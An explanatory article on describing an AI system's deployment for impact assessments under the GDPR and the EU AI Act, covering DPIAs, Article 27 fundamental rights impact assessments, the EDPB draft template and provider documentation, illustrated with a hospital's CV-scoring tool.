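# Describing how an AI system is deployed, as the basis for an impact assessment

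## What a deployment description is and why an assessment needs one

An AI impact assessment is a written study of how an artificial intelligence system may affect people, which an organisation normally carries out before it starts using the system. A city council might assess software that sorts benefit claims, or a university might assess a program that watches students through their webcams during an exam. According to ISO (2025), the international standards body, the aim is to find out how a system's foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and society. Some organisations do this voluntarily, but the law requires it of others. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky processing of personal data. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will require a fundamental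 rights impact assessment (FRIA) from certain organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026).

The deployment description comes at the front of the assessment. It is a written account of what the system is for, which people and organisations have to do with it, what data goes in and comes out, and under what conditions it runs. Assessors later judge whether the system is safe or fair largely from this description, which contains no verdict of its own.

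### From description to decision

Methods divide the work differently, but an assessor nearly always does five things: describe the system and its setting, look for ways it could harm people, judge how likely and how serious each harm is, choose measures to reduce the risks, and decide whether the system should go ahead. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sorts this work into three phases: planning and scoping, risk analysis, and risk management. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, also has three phases, with record-keeping, monitoring and consultation running alongside them.

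Describing a system overlaps with identifying its risks. Mantelero's 2024 article places risk identification in the second phase in one passage and in the first phase in another. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, combines it with planning and scoping. The placement varies because an assessor who has listed who will come into contact with the system has already done much of the work of identifying who could be harmed.

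*Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Rintamäki and Pandit, 2024) lists four possible outcomes for the decision at the end of an assessment. The organisation should not use the system if the risk is unacceptable or if a high risk remains after the safeguards. In the other two outcomes, the remaining risk is acceptable to the organisation, or the safeguards have dealt with all of it. Mantelero would have the assessor ask whether the organisation needs AI at all, first right after the description and again at the end, when the assessor can compare the likely impacts with those of a solution without AI.

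The later steps of an impact assessment depend on what the first step, the deployment description, records. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) quotes the clause on risks in Article 27 of the AI Act, which covers harm to the groups "identified under point (c)", meaning those the organisation has already listed. If a group is not on the list, the clause does not require the organisation to assess risks to it. The paper's own method also depends on a list. The assessor writes down the scenarios in which the system will operate, S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>n</sub>, and asks of each one whether the system could lead to a breach of a legal obligation that applies there. A scenario left off the list does not affect the result, however dangerous it is.

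Suppose a university describes its exam software as a system that monitors students. A student's sister walks through the room, the camera records her, and the software raises an alarm because it has detected another person. Nobody has asked what happens to the recording of her, because the description does not mention her. Leaving out data causes the same problem. If an employer forgets to mention that its recruitment software also reads applicants' postcodes, no assessor will check whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity.

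This argument is about how assessments are built, and it gives no estimate of how often descriptions leave out something that matters. Assessors can also revise their work, since Mantelero reads the AI Act as requiring the organisation to repeat the assessment when the technology or its context changes. But repeating it corrects an omission only if somebody has noticed it. The people most likely to notice are those left out of the description, and Mantelero criticises the Act for putting too little emphasis on involving them.

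### One model, two uses

A phone maker and a recruitment company might both build the same face-analysis model into their products. The model turns a picture of a face into a set of measurements. The phone compares these with its owner's measurements and unlocks if they match. The recruitment company's video interview tool converts them into a score for how attentive an applicant seems, and an employer invites only the applicants with high scores.

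Now suppose that the model makes more mistakes on people with darker skin. The phone owner is annoyed and types in a passcode. The applicant loses a chance at a job, probably without learning why, and the employer may be discriminating unlawfully because the mistakes fall mostly on one group. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, so an assessor who had only the model and its test results could not tell whether its mistakes would cause minor annoyance or serious harm.

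*The landscape of facial processing applications* (Hupont, Tolan and colleagues, 2022) observes that researchers generally study tasks such as face detection or expression recognition without considering a particular scenario or purpose, and it sets out to identify the 60 most relevant real-world applications. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2025) used a large language model to generate 138 uses of facial recognition, then sorted them by the risk levels of the AI Act. Three compliance experts from the researchers' company labelled a sample of 18 uses, and the researchers labelled the other 120. They put 10 uses (7%) in the category of unacceptable risk, 66 (48%) in high risk and 62 (45%) in limited or low risk. A handful of people at one company made these judgements, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but because the technology was the same throughout,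 the spread across risk levels probably reflects differences in how it is used.

In that study, the language model also assigned risk levels, and it disagreed with the experts on 14 uses. The experts found too little information to settle on a level for these uses, while the model labelled them low risk. When a description lacks detail, a careless assessor may well rate a use as low risk instead of recognising that there is too little information to judge.

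A good description does not guarantee a good judgement either. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to rate the risk of a similar set of facial recognition uses, each described with its purpose and the people involved. More than half of the uses counted as high-risk or prohibited in the study's classification under the AI Act, but the developers, who did not see that classification, thought most of them only slightly risky for society.

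### The four parts of a description

The *purpose* is the task the organisation wants done and the system's part in it. "Choosing which 40 of 400 applicants a recruiter will interview" is specific enough to assess, unlike "better hiring", because it shows that 360 applicants will be rejected without an interview.

The part on *people and organisations* records who made the system, who runs it, who works with it and who is affected by it. These roles are easy to confuse, so a separate section below explains them.

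*Data* covers the system's inputs and outputs. The AI Act's definition of input data includes data the system acquires directly as well as data supplied to it, so whatever a camera captures belongs in the description. An assessor also needs to know what form the output takes (a score, an alarm, a recommendation) and what people do with it.

The *conditions of use* are the easiest part to neglect. They include the equipment and interfaces, the place, how long and how often the system runs, and who supervises it. Mantelero describes a health screening programme in which the AI system works correctly but poor diagnostic instruments supply its data, which increases false positives and false negatives. In another of Mantelero's examples, public officials use a decision-support system in a humanitarian emergency. Under stress, people enter worse data and handle the system less well than on an ordinary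 working day, so the risks grow even though the software is unchanged.

### Who is who

The AI Act defines the two most important roles, provider and deployer. In the current text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The other roles in the table come from the research literature and earlier drafts of the Act.

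| Role | Meaning | Unlocking a phone | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name | The phone maker | The recruitment software company |
| Deployer | Uses the system under its own authority | Nobody, if the owner uses the phone privately | The employer |
| End-user | Operates the system or acts on its output | The owner | The recruiter |
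| AI subject | A person to whom the system's output applies, whether anyone intended that or not | The owner, and anyone else who looks into the camera | The applicants, and a flatmate who walks into the picture |
| Affected persons | Everyone the use may touch, including AI subjects, bystanders and people it excludes | Also friends whose messages are on the phone | Also people who do not apply because they have no camera |

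One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a council builds a tool for its own staff and puts it into service under its own name.

The distinction between intended and unintended AI subjects comes from *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a summary sheet for a given use of an AI system. In its exam example, the student sitting the test is an intended subject and anyone else in the room is an unintended one. An AI subject also differs from a data subject, the GDPR's term for a person whose personal data an organisation processes. A former manager whom an applicant names as a referee is a data subject, but the recruitment tool does not score the manager. Rintamäki and Pandit found that the definition of a data subject did not fit when they tried to reuse a list of data subjects for the fundamental rights assessment.

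A deployer cannot use the Act's definitions to work out who counts as an affected person. The version that the European Parliament adopted in 2023, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined an affected person as any person or group "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system". Article 3 of the final law omits that definition, although it still uses the term when it explains AI literacy. The article does define "subject", but only as a person who takes part in real-world tests of a system.

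In everyday speech, the user of a recruitment tool is the recruiter. In the Commission's original proposal, which *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reprints with comments from member states, the user is the body that uses the system under its authority, which means the employer. Parliament changed the word to "deployer" in June 2023, according to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*. This looks more like a new label than a category that Parliament added, as Mantelero calls it, because the definition is nearly word for word the old one for "user". The old sense has survived in research: for Herdel and colleagues, the "AI user" of a system that tracks attendance is the school. When filling in an older template, it therefore helps to check which meaning applies, because entering the recruiter's name where the template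 means the employer leaves the responsible organisation out of the description.

### What the provider intends and what the deployer does

A deployer can usually start from the provider's own statement of what the system is for. The AI Act calls this the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider sets it out in the sales material, the technical documentation (which the provider of a high-risk system must keep) and the instructions for use (which tell deployers how to use the system properly).

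Rintamäki and Pandit distinguish the intended purpose, which is why somebody needs the system, from the intended use, which is how that purpose applies in a specific deployment. A system with one intended purpose can have several intended uses that differ in their input and output data, the people concerned, and the surrounding hardware and software. This distinction is an interpretation of Article 27 and is not clear-cut in the Act, whose definition of intended purpose already mentions context and conditions. It is still useful because different parties describe the purpose and the use, and they know different things.

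Two companies could use the same interview tool, sold for ranking applicants for customer-service jobs, in very different ways. An airline might use it on adults who sit at their own laptops, and have a recruiter watch every interview regardless of the score. A supermarket chain might use it on sixteen-year-olds who want weekend work and record themselves on their phones, and automatically reject the lower-scoring half. Both uses may fall within the tool's intended purpose, yet an assessment of the airline's use would be of little help to the teenagers. Mantelero argues that a provider cannot foresee or properly manage some elements of risk, such as the particular vulnerabilities of the people concerned. The deployer can, but only if the provider has given it adequate information about the risks and the system is open enough for the deployer to adapt. A deployer who copies the intended purpose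 into the assessment therefore still has to describe how it uses the system.

A deployment description is easy to confuse with a datasheet or a model card, which may also come with a system but document its components. A datasheet records details of a dataset, such as where the data came from and how its makers collected it. A model card reports details of a trained model, such as its training, its test results and the tasks its developers think it suits. Golpayegani and colleagues also treat these as component documents, linking from their summary sheet to the papers for each dataset and model and leaving the detail there. They cite a comparison of 36 documentation practices that found a gap in describing the AI system as a whole and its context of use. Model cards have a section for intended uses, but developers often leave it blank. Herdel and colleagues cite a study of some 32,000 model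 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, which found that developers had completed the sections on intended uses and on bias, risks and limitations in only 17 to 23% of cards. Even a developer who completes every section will usually not know about a specific deployment, such as a supermarket's plan to use the model on sixteen-year-olds.

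## The systematic description in a data protection impact assessment

Organisations in the EU have had to write descriptions of this kind since the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, so the DPIA is several years older than the AI Act's assessment. Rijo (2026) describes the system it replaced in *DPIA*, an explainer for the news site PPC Land. Under a 1995 directive, organisations notified regulators of most processing of personal data, and regulators checked the risky cases in advance. Article 35 of the GDPR moved these advance checks to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the controller must assess that risk in writing before the processing begins.

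The deployer of an AI system is usually the controller for the personal data the system processes. A provider that hosts the software for the deployer is usually a *processor*, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The DPIA covers the processing as a whole, whatever software the controller uses. If a hospital recruits nurses with an online form, an AI tool that scores CVs, and a spreadsheet, one DPIA can cover all three, and the AI tool may take up only a few lines of it.

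Suppose this is a public hospital, and the tool scores 400 applicants so that a recruiter can choose 40 to interview. The hospital would almost certainly need a DPIA. Article 35 always requires one when automated evaluation of people leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In less clear cases, the controller can use nine criteria from the Article 29 Working Party, then the body of EU regulators. Processing that meets two of them will usually need a DPIA, and the CV tool meets at least two because it scores people and is an innovative technology.

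If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which has eight weeks to give advice and can take another six in complex cases. A controller that skips a required DPIA can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A controller can also be fined after completing one. According to Rijo, the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35.

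### What the law requires and what it leaves open

Article 35(7) sets four minimum elements: a description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks, and the measures to deal with them. The first, in point (a), must be a "systematic description" of the processing operations and their purposes, including any legitimate interest (one of the six legal grounds for processing personal data) on which the controller relies. The GDPR prescribes no format for this description. It also does not explain what makes a description systematic, as Pandit and Rintamäki point out in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2024).

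Regulators filled part of the gap with guidelines in 2017. According to the EU research project PANELFIT, the Working Party wanted the description to include:

- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing
- the personal data, its recipients and how long the controller stores it
- a functional description of the operation
- the technical and human resources, such as hardware

Pandit and Rintamäki went further and collected the information that a controller needs to comply with its other duties, under the articles on people's rights, safeguards, security, record-keeping and consultation with regulators. For instance, a controller has to know the storage period because it has to tell people how long it will keep their data. The resulting list has 18 items in four groups.

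| Group | Items listed by Pandit and Rintamäki |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Purposes of the processing; legal bases; necessity; proportionality |
| Data | Personal data and any special categories; inferences or predictions; data quality |
| People and organisations | Data subjects and any vulnerable groups among them; organisations and their roles, such as controllers and recipients |
| Operations | Processing operations; automation; profiling, scoring and decision-making; scale; duration, including storage and deletion; location; cross-border transfers; technical safeguards; organisational safeguards |

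The list covers more than point (a) of Article 35(7) requires. Necessity and proportionality fall under point (b), and the safeguards under point (d). The list is better understood as everything an assessor should have before judging the risks.

Under *purposes*, the hospital has to say what the tool is for and justify using it. To assess necessity, it has to ask whether the tool works and whether something less intrusive would do the same job. For example, two recruiters with a checklist might get through 400 CVs in a week. To show proportionality, it needs to establish a logical link between the tool and its objective, which is hard if nobody knows whether high-scoring applicants make better nurses.

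The *data* group includes special categories, such as data on health, ethnic origin or trade union membership, which the GDPR protects more strictly. It also covers data quality. For example, if the software misreads two-column CVs, the hospital holds incomplete records of those applicants and will use them to rank the applicants.

Job applicants may count as vulnerable even if they are healthy adults. The usual test is whether an imbalance of power makes it hard for them to refuse, and someone who needs the job is unlikely to object to the software.

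It helps that automation, scoring and decision-making are listed separately among the *operations*. A recruiter might read all 400 CVs and use the score as a second opinion, or might open only the 40 at the top. The software and the scores would be the same, but in the second case the tool has in effect rejected 360 people. This distinction will soon matter in practice, because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement for 2027. It said in November 2026 that the action would cover candidate screening tools and the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

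### Following a CV through the system

A list of data types does not show where the data goes. For that, the hospital can follow one CV from the moment it arrives until the last copy disappears:

1. The *sources* are the hospital's website, where applicants upload CVs, and a job site that forwards others. The hospital also records what it tells applicants on each route, since those who use the job site may never see its privacy notice.
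2. The *input* is the whole CV, which often contains more than the hospital wanted: a photograph, a date of birth, a year of sick leave, membership of a nurses' union. It may also name referees, who have not applied for anything.
3. During *processing*, the tool extracts qualifications and work history, compares them with the job advertisement and calculates a score. The hospital notes whether the tool adds anything from elsewhere, such as records of earlier applications.
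4. The *output* is a score from 0 to 100, a place in the ranking and an estimate of how likely the applicant is to leave within a year.
5. The *recipients* include the recruiter, who sees all the scores, and the ward manager, who sees the shortlist. The provider and the cloud company that hosts its servers also receive the data, as processor and sub-processor.
6. *Storage* happens in two places. The hospital keeps the CVs on its own server, but the scores stay in the provider's cloud account, where different people can open them.
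7. For *deletion*, the hospital erases unsuccessful applicants' CVs after six months. Unless its contract with the provider also covers the scores, those may remain for years.
8. A *transfer abroad* takes place if the cloud company keeps a copy outside the EU. The hospital names the country and the legal mechanism, for example standard contractual clauses or an official decision that the country protects data adequately.

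A score attached to a named applicant is personal data about her, and so is a prediction that she will leave within a year. These outputs are easy to overlook because nobody collected them from the applicant. Pandit and Rintamäki list inferences and predictions as a separate item, with examples from the GDPR's recitals such as performance at work, health and reliability. The hospital should list each output alongside the contents of the CV, with a purpose and a storage period. It also has to be ready to show the score to an applicant who uses the GDPR's right of access.

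An AI system's output can be more sensitive than its input. The hospital can't learn anything definite about an applicant's health from a gap between two jobs. But if the tool labels the gap "probable illness", the hospital arguably now holds health data, even if the guess is wrong.

The hospital knows its recruiters and deletion rules, but only the provider can explain how the tool calculates a score or where the cloud company keeps its copies. Processors have to assist with a DPIA. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires deployers to use the information that providers supply under Article 13 when they carry out a DPIA, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. If the provider answers vaguely, the hospital's description of the third step will be vague too, and unfair treatment of applicants is most likely to begin at that step.

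### The EDPB's draft template

For eight years there was no common European form for data protection impact assessments. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), adopted on 10 March 2026, is a first draft of one. Its opening pages cover the controller, the processors, the launch date and the reasons for doing a DPIA. It also has a field where the controller states what the assessment leaves out and why.

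In the systematic description, which comes next, the controller fills in a table listing each item of personal data and the people it concerns, with a tick-box for special categories. A second table links each purpose to the data it needs, which should make it easy to spot an item without a purpose, such as an applicant's date of birth. A third table covers secondary uses. If the provider wants to train its next model on the hospital's applications, the hospital has to mention this here and explain under what conditions it would allow it.

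Three free-text fields follow. The *nature* of the processing is how the controller handles the data and with what technology. Its *scope* is the volume of data, the number of people, the geographical reach and how often the processing affects each person. The *context* includes the controller's relationship with those people and any vulnerable groups among them. The controller then breaks the processing into stages, ideally with a diagram, and lists the equipment and other resources used at each stage. The last table of the description covers compliance with any approved codes of conduct.

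The instructions are in a separate guide, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026). It defines resources to include servers, laptops, staff, buildings, contracts, AI models and APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data). Controllers need to list only the resources whose compromise could plausibly have more than a trivial effect on people's rights, and can group them.

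The draft is thorough about where data goes but less thorough about what an AI system does with it. Its five types of operation are collection, use, storage, sharing and deletion. Entering the CV, processing it and producing the output all fall under "use", so a controller could cover the entire scoring process with one row that reads "software ranks applicants". The explainer includes an instruction to describe any profiling or automated decision-making at this point, but the form has no prompt for it and no section on AI.

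Recipients and storage periods have their own table later, in the part about compliance, although the Working Party counted them as part of the description. A hospital that copies only the description into its FRIA would omit that table.

Use of the template is voluntary, but probably won't remain so in practice for long. In its 14 April 2026 announcement of a public consultation, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, the EDPB said that all data protection authorities would take steps to adopt the template after the consultation, either as their only standard or as a "meta-template" with which national forms must agree. The law firm Matheson describes a pending EU proposal for the European Commission to adopt a binding common template and method, which could make use of the template mandatory.

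### Objections to the draft

On 9 June 2026, the day the consultation closed, the European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation* (2026) called the draft overly complex and duplicative and argued that it went beyond Article 35 in several respects. The federation supports a common European approach but objects that banks would have to copy out information they already keep in other records. It wants them to be able to refer to those records instead. It also doubts that a template will stay voluntary if every authority adopts it.

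The federation's most concrete objection concerns the table of personal data. If "item or element" means the smallest unit of data, it says, a single DPIA could need hundreds or even thousands of entries, and the later table on storage periods would grow too. The criticism seems fair. The EDPB lets controllers group their equipment but gives no similar permission for data. For the hospital, a single entry for "CV" would be too coarse, because it would hide the photograph and the sick leave, but separate rows for street and house number would add nothing useful.

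The claim that the draft exceeds the law is harder to judge. Article 35(7)(a) mentions only operations, purposes and legitimate interests, so on a literal reading the federation is right. But the Working Party's 2017 guidance, issued before the GDPR applied, already included data, recipients, storage periods and equipment. For much of what the banks call new, the only change is that it now has a box on a form, which makes it look compulsory.

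The federation also wants the EDPB to delete the wording that has controllers state what they left out and why, because it finds the value of this wording unclear. The value is fairly clear for an AI system, since a hospital that has to write "we did not consider the provider's use of CVs for training" has at least noticed the omission, and a regulator can ask about it.

Other respondents disagreed about how the template should change. Video Games Europe, an industry association, shared the banks' fear that DPIAs would become catalogues that go beyond Article 35. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' organisations, supported the template but suggested separating core fields from those needed only for complex or risky processing. It also asked for a short prompt on AI and a list of changes that should trigger a review, such as new AI features. The d.pia.lab, a research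 group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wanted more systematic involvement of data subjects, publication of the results and better coordination with assessments under the AI Act.

The EDPB has not publicly answered the banks. But in its explainer, written before the consultation, it defends some repetition because the same fact can serve different functions in different sections and each mandatory element should be easy to trace. In late October 2026, the consultation page, EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment*, still described the final version as forthcoming. When the EDPB finalised an unrelated set of recommendations in November, it also published a report on its consultation on them, so it may reply to the banks when it publishes the finished template.

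### How much of a DPIA can go into a FRIA

A deployer that needs a FRIA will usually need a DPIA as well. In *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues compared the GDPR's conditions for a DPIA with Annex III of the AI Act, which lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including recruitment. They identified 25 high-risk conditions in the annex, of which 22 require a DPIA and three may require one, depending on the application. These figures come from reading legal texts and do not show how many real systems fall under each condition. National rules also differ, so an activity that needs a DPIA in one country may not need one in another. The researchers found 94 distinct conditions for a DPIA across the GDPR, the EU guidelines and the lists of 30 national authorities.

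If a DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27 of the AI Act, the FRIA "shall complement" it, but the Act does not explain how. Pandit and Rintamäki see two possibilities. The hospital could add what the FRIA still needs to a finished DPIA, or it could carry out both assessments together, using the same facts. Adding to a finished DPIA saves more work if the DPIA is recent, while doing both together makes more sense for a new system, because the technical information gathered for the FRIA can also improve the DPIA.

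They compared their 18 items with a longer list for the FRIA and found that most of the description fits both assessments: the purposes, the personal data, the people, the operations, their scale and location, any profiling or decisions, the safeguards and the quality of the data. The hospital could reuse nearly all of its account of how the CV moves through the system. The DPIA also needs the legal basis, which has no counterpart in the FRIA, while the FRIA needs information that a DPIA does not need to include.

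| Missing from a DPIA | Example from the hospital | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personal data | The tool's list of recognised nursing diplomas | Nurses who trained abroad score lower if their diploma is not on it |
| User interfaces | The recruiter's screen shows the top 40 and hides the rest on later pages | The recruiter is unlikely to notice a score that is wrongly low |
| Provenance, including training and validation data | The provider trained the model on hiring decisions at private clinics | The model may reproduce those clinics' preferences |
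| Planned changes | The provider retrains the model every three months | Scores that the hospital checked in January may be different in April |

A DPIA may still cover some of these omissions. If the provider trained the model on real people's CVs, the training data falls under the GDPR, and a screen that explains a score can count as a safeguard in a DPIA. The diploma list is the clearest gap, since it contains no personal data but could keep a qualified nurse from getting an interview.

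The two assessments also cover different people. If the online form does not work with a nurse's screen reader and she gives up before entering her name, she may never become a data subject. The hospital's DPIA could then be complete without her. For the FRIA, Pandit and Rintamäki want the deployer to consider people the system excludes as well as those it processes, because exclusion can amount to discrimination.

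Their comparison has not yet been tested much. They only matched two lists of information, without trying to convert a completed DPIA, and left the detailed alignment of the two laws to later work. A few practitioners have already merged the forms. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, places its description of the AI system between those of the processing operations and the organisations involved.

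## The EU AI Act's Article 27 and the Commission's draft questionnaire

The public hospital that wants software to score 400 nursing applicants needs a FRIA as well as a DPIA, because it is a public body and Annex III of the AI Act counts recruitment as a high-risk use. Many organisations that use high-risk systems need no FRIA at all. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty falls on three groups of deployers:

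- bodies governed by public law, such as the hospital or a city council
- private companies that provide public services, such as a firm that runs care homes for a city
- anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance

The first two groups need a FRIA for every high-risk use in Annex III except safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. A private bank usually belongs only to the third group, so it needs a FRIA for its credit scoring but not for its recruitment software.

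The supermarket chain that automatically rejects the lower-scoring half of its sixteen-year-old applicants is in none of these groups. It would almost certainly have to carry out a DPIA, but it does not have to carry out a FRIA, even though its software decides more on its own than the hospital's does. For most uses, the duty depends on the kind of organisation deploying the system, not on how much the system can harm people.

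### Deadlines and reporting

The hospital has to complete its FRIA before it first uses the tool. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. It has to update the information if it considers that any part has changed. This leaves the hospital to judge when an update is needed, though it may not know that the provider has retrained the model.

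The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the regulation, the Act applies to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. On this wording, a private bank could sign a contract in 2029 for credit-scoring software that first went on sale in 2026 and owe no FRIA as long as the design does not change significantly. The rule is hard to apply to software that is regularly retrained. For example, it is unclear whether the hospital's provider changes the design when it retrains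 the model every three months.

Once the FRIA is complete, the hospital notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems on the market, and sends it the completed template. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the FRIA or reply, so the hospital could start scoring applicants the next day. Deployers may be exempt from notifying the authority if it has let a system skip the usual checks for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

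A public authority that uses a high-risk system has to register that use in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings, but not the description they are based on. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body that needs the full FRIA for its work can request it from the market surveillance authority, which has to supply it without undue delay. Article 27 does not give applicants this right.

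The penalty for a missing FRIA depends largely on national law. Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher, for breaches of the provisions it lists, but it does not list Article 27. The European Parliament and Council added two other provisions to the list in 2026 and still left Article 27 off.

### The six points of the assessment

Article 27(1) sets out what a FRIA must contain in points (a) to (f), which the 2026 amendments left unchanged.

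| Point | What the deployer has to write | Type of work | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Description | The tool scores 400 applications for ward posts and a recruiter interviews 40 people |
| (b) | The period and frequency of use | Description | Four recruitment rounds a year under a three-year contract |
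| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context | Description | Applicants, including nurses who trained abroad, and people who cannot use the online form |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information | Assessment | Nurses with foreign diplomas get low scores and lose interviews |
| (e) | How it carries out human oversight, following the instructions for use | Safeguard | A second recruiter reads 30 low-scoring CVs in each round |
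| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Safeguard | Applicants can ask for a fresh review, and the head of recruitment can suspend the tool |

For point (a), the hospital could write "recruitment of nursing staff", which would be true but of little use. An assessor needs to know how recruitment worked before the tool (two recruiters read everything), when the score appears, and who can overrule it. The phrase "in line with its intended purpose" also requires the hospital to compare its own process with the provider's statement of what the tool is for. If the two do not match, the hospital may have become a provider itself.

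An assessor needs the period and frequency of use described under point (b) to estimate the scale of any harm. Four rounds of 400 applicants make 1,600 people a year. If the tool wrongly gives 2% of them a low score, that is 32 nurses a year and 96 over the three-year contract. An assessor who knows only that the hospital uses the tool "regularly" cannot do this calculation.

Point (c) is part of the description, but it requires judgement because the hospital has to decide who is "likely" to be affected. Anyone it leaves out is also left out of point (d). The phrase "in the specific context" rules out an answer such as "job applicants" copied from the provider's brochure, because this hospital might recruit a third of its nurses from abroad while another employer with the same software recruits none.

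None of the six points is specifically about data, so the hospital could answer them all without mentioning that CVs contain photographs or that the tool also reads records of earlier applications. The list also has no point on equipment or interfaces, so it doesn't directly require the hospital to mention that the recruiter's screen hides everyone below the top 40. These facts could go under (a) or (d), but only if the person filling in the form thinks of them.

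Article 27(1) also does not include a necessity test like the one in a DPIA. The hospital has to describe the process that uses the tool, but it does not have to explain why two recruiters with a checklist would not be enough.

### What the provider knows and what the deployer receives

Much of the information the hospital needs for point (d) originates in the technical documentation required by Article 11, which the hospital has no right to see. The provider must keep this documentation for the authorities for ten years. Its contents, listed in Annex IV, include the system's intended purpose and design, the origin of the training data, how the provider selected and labelled that data, the test results, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

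The instructions for use are the only substantial part of this file that the provider must give to deployers. Article 13 requires them to be concise, complete, correct and clear, and specifies the minimum information they must contain.

| Fact | Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Place in the FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Included | Included | (a) |
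| Overall accuracy | Included, with the reasons for choosing the measures | Included, with circumstances that may affect it | (d) |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Included | Included "when appropriate" | (c) and (d) |
| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Relevant information "when appropriate" | (d) |
| Human oversight | The provider's assessment of what is needed | The measures, including aids to interpreting the output | (e) |
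| Test logs and signed test reports | Included | Not required | None |

Suppose the provider has tested the tool and found that it agrees with experienced recruiters on 92% of nurses who trained in the country and 74% of those who trained abroad. If one nurse in nine trained abroad, the overall figure is 90%. All three numbers belong in the technical documentation. A careful provider would also include them in the instructions, but a less careful one might give only the 90% and add that unusual qualifications can affect results.

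The hospital could argue that the second version breaches Article 13, which also requires the provider to disclose known circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. But the hospital would first have to suspect that the 74% figure exists. Until then, its FRIA will give a correct overall figure but omit the group most likely to be harmed.

The hospital is not entitled to the training data, the source code, the test logs or the risk management file. The market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation from the provider, and an equality body can request it through that authority, so both can learn more about the tool than the hospital that uses it. The hospital also cannot assume that an outsider has checked this documentation, because the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) for recruitment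 tools and most other uses in Annex III.

These limits are reasonable in some cases. Training data may contain other people's CVs, a design file given to every customer would soon reach the provider's competitors, and a small hospital would struggle to make sense of hundreds of pages of test reports. But these concerns don't justify withholding the 74%, which fits on one line and reveals nothing about how the software works.

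The European Parliament and Council extended the option of simplified technical documentation from small and medium-sized companies to small mid-caps, the next size up. These providers still have to cover the elements of Annex IV but can do so on a shorter form, which the Commission has to produce. A provider that writes less down for the regulator may also have less to pass on to its customers.

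A deployer can do something about this before it signs a contract. Providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III have to upload their instructions for use to the EU database, so once a system is registered, the hospital can read its instructions while comparing products. It can then require accuracy figures for foreign-trained nurses, or notice of each retraining, in the contract. A large hospital group will have more success with such demands than a village council. The European Commission could help by explaining when it is "appropriate" to give figures for particular groups. It says it is preparing guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers.

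Other facts are missing because the deployer has not looked at its own systems. In *The FRIA is coming*, an October 2026 article for privacy professionals, Kumar reports that compliance teams can usually describe the model, the vendor and the intended use, but are much less sure what the system can reach once it is connected to the organisation's email, personnel files or legal documents. These are one practitioner's impressions, but they show why the lack of a point on data matters. If the hospital connects the CV tool to its personnel system, the tool might find a former employee's sick leave when she applies again. The provider cannot warn the hospital, because the hospital controls the connection and the permissions.

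### When the deployer changes the purpose

A deployer that departs far enough from the provider's plans becomes a provider under Article 25. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists the three ways this happens: the deployer sells or uses someone else's high-risk system under its own brand, substantially modifies it, or repurposes a system for a high-risk use.

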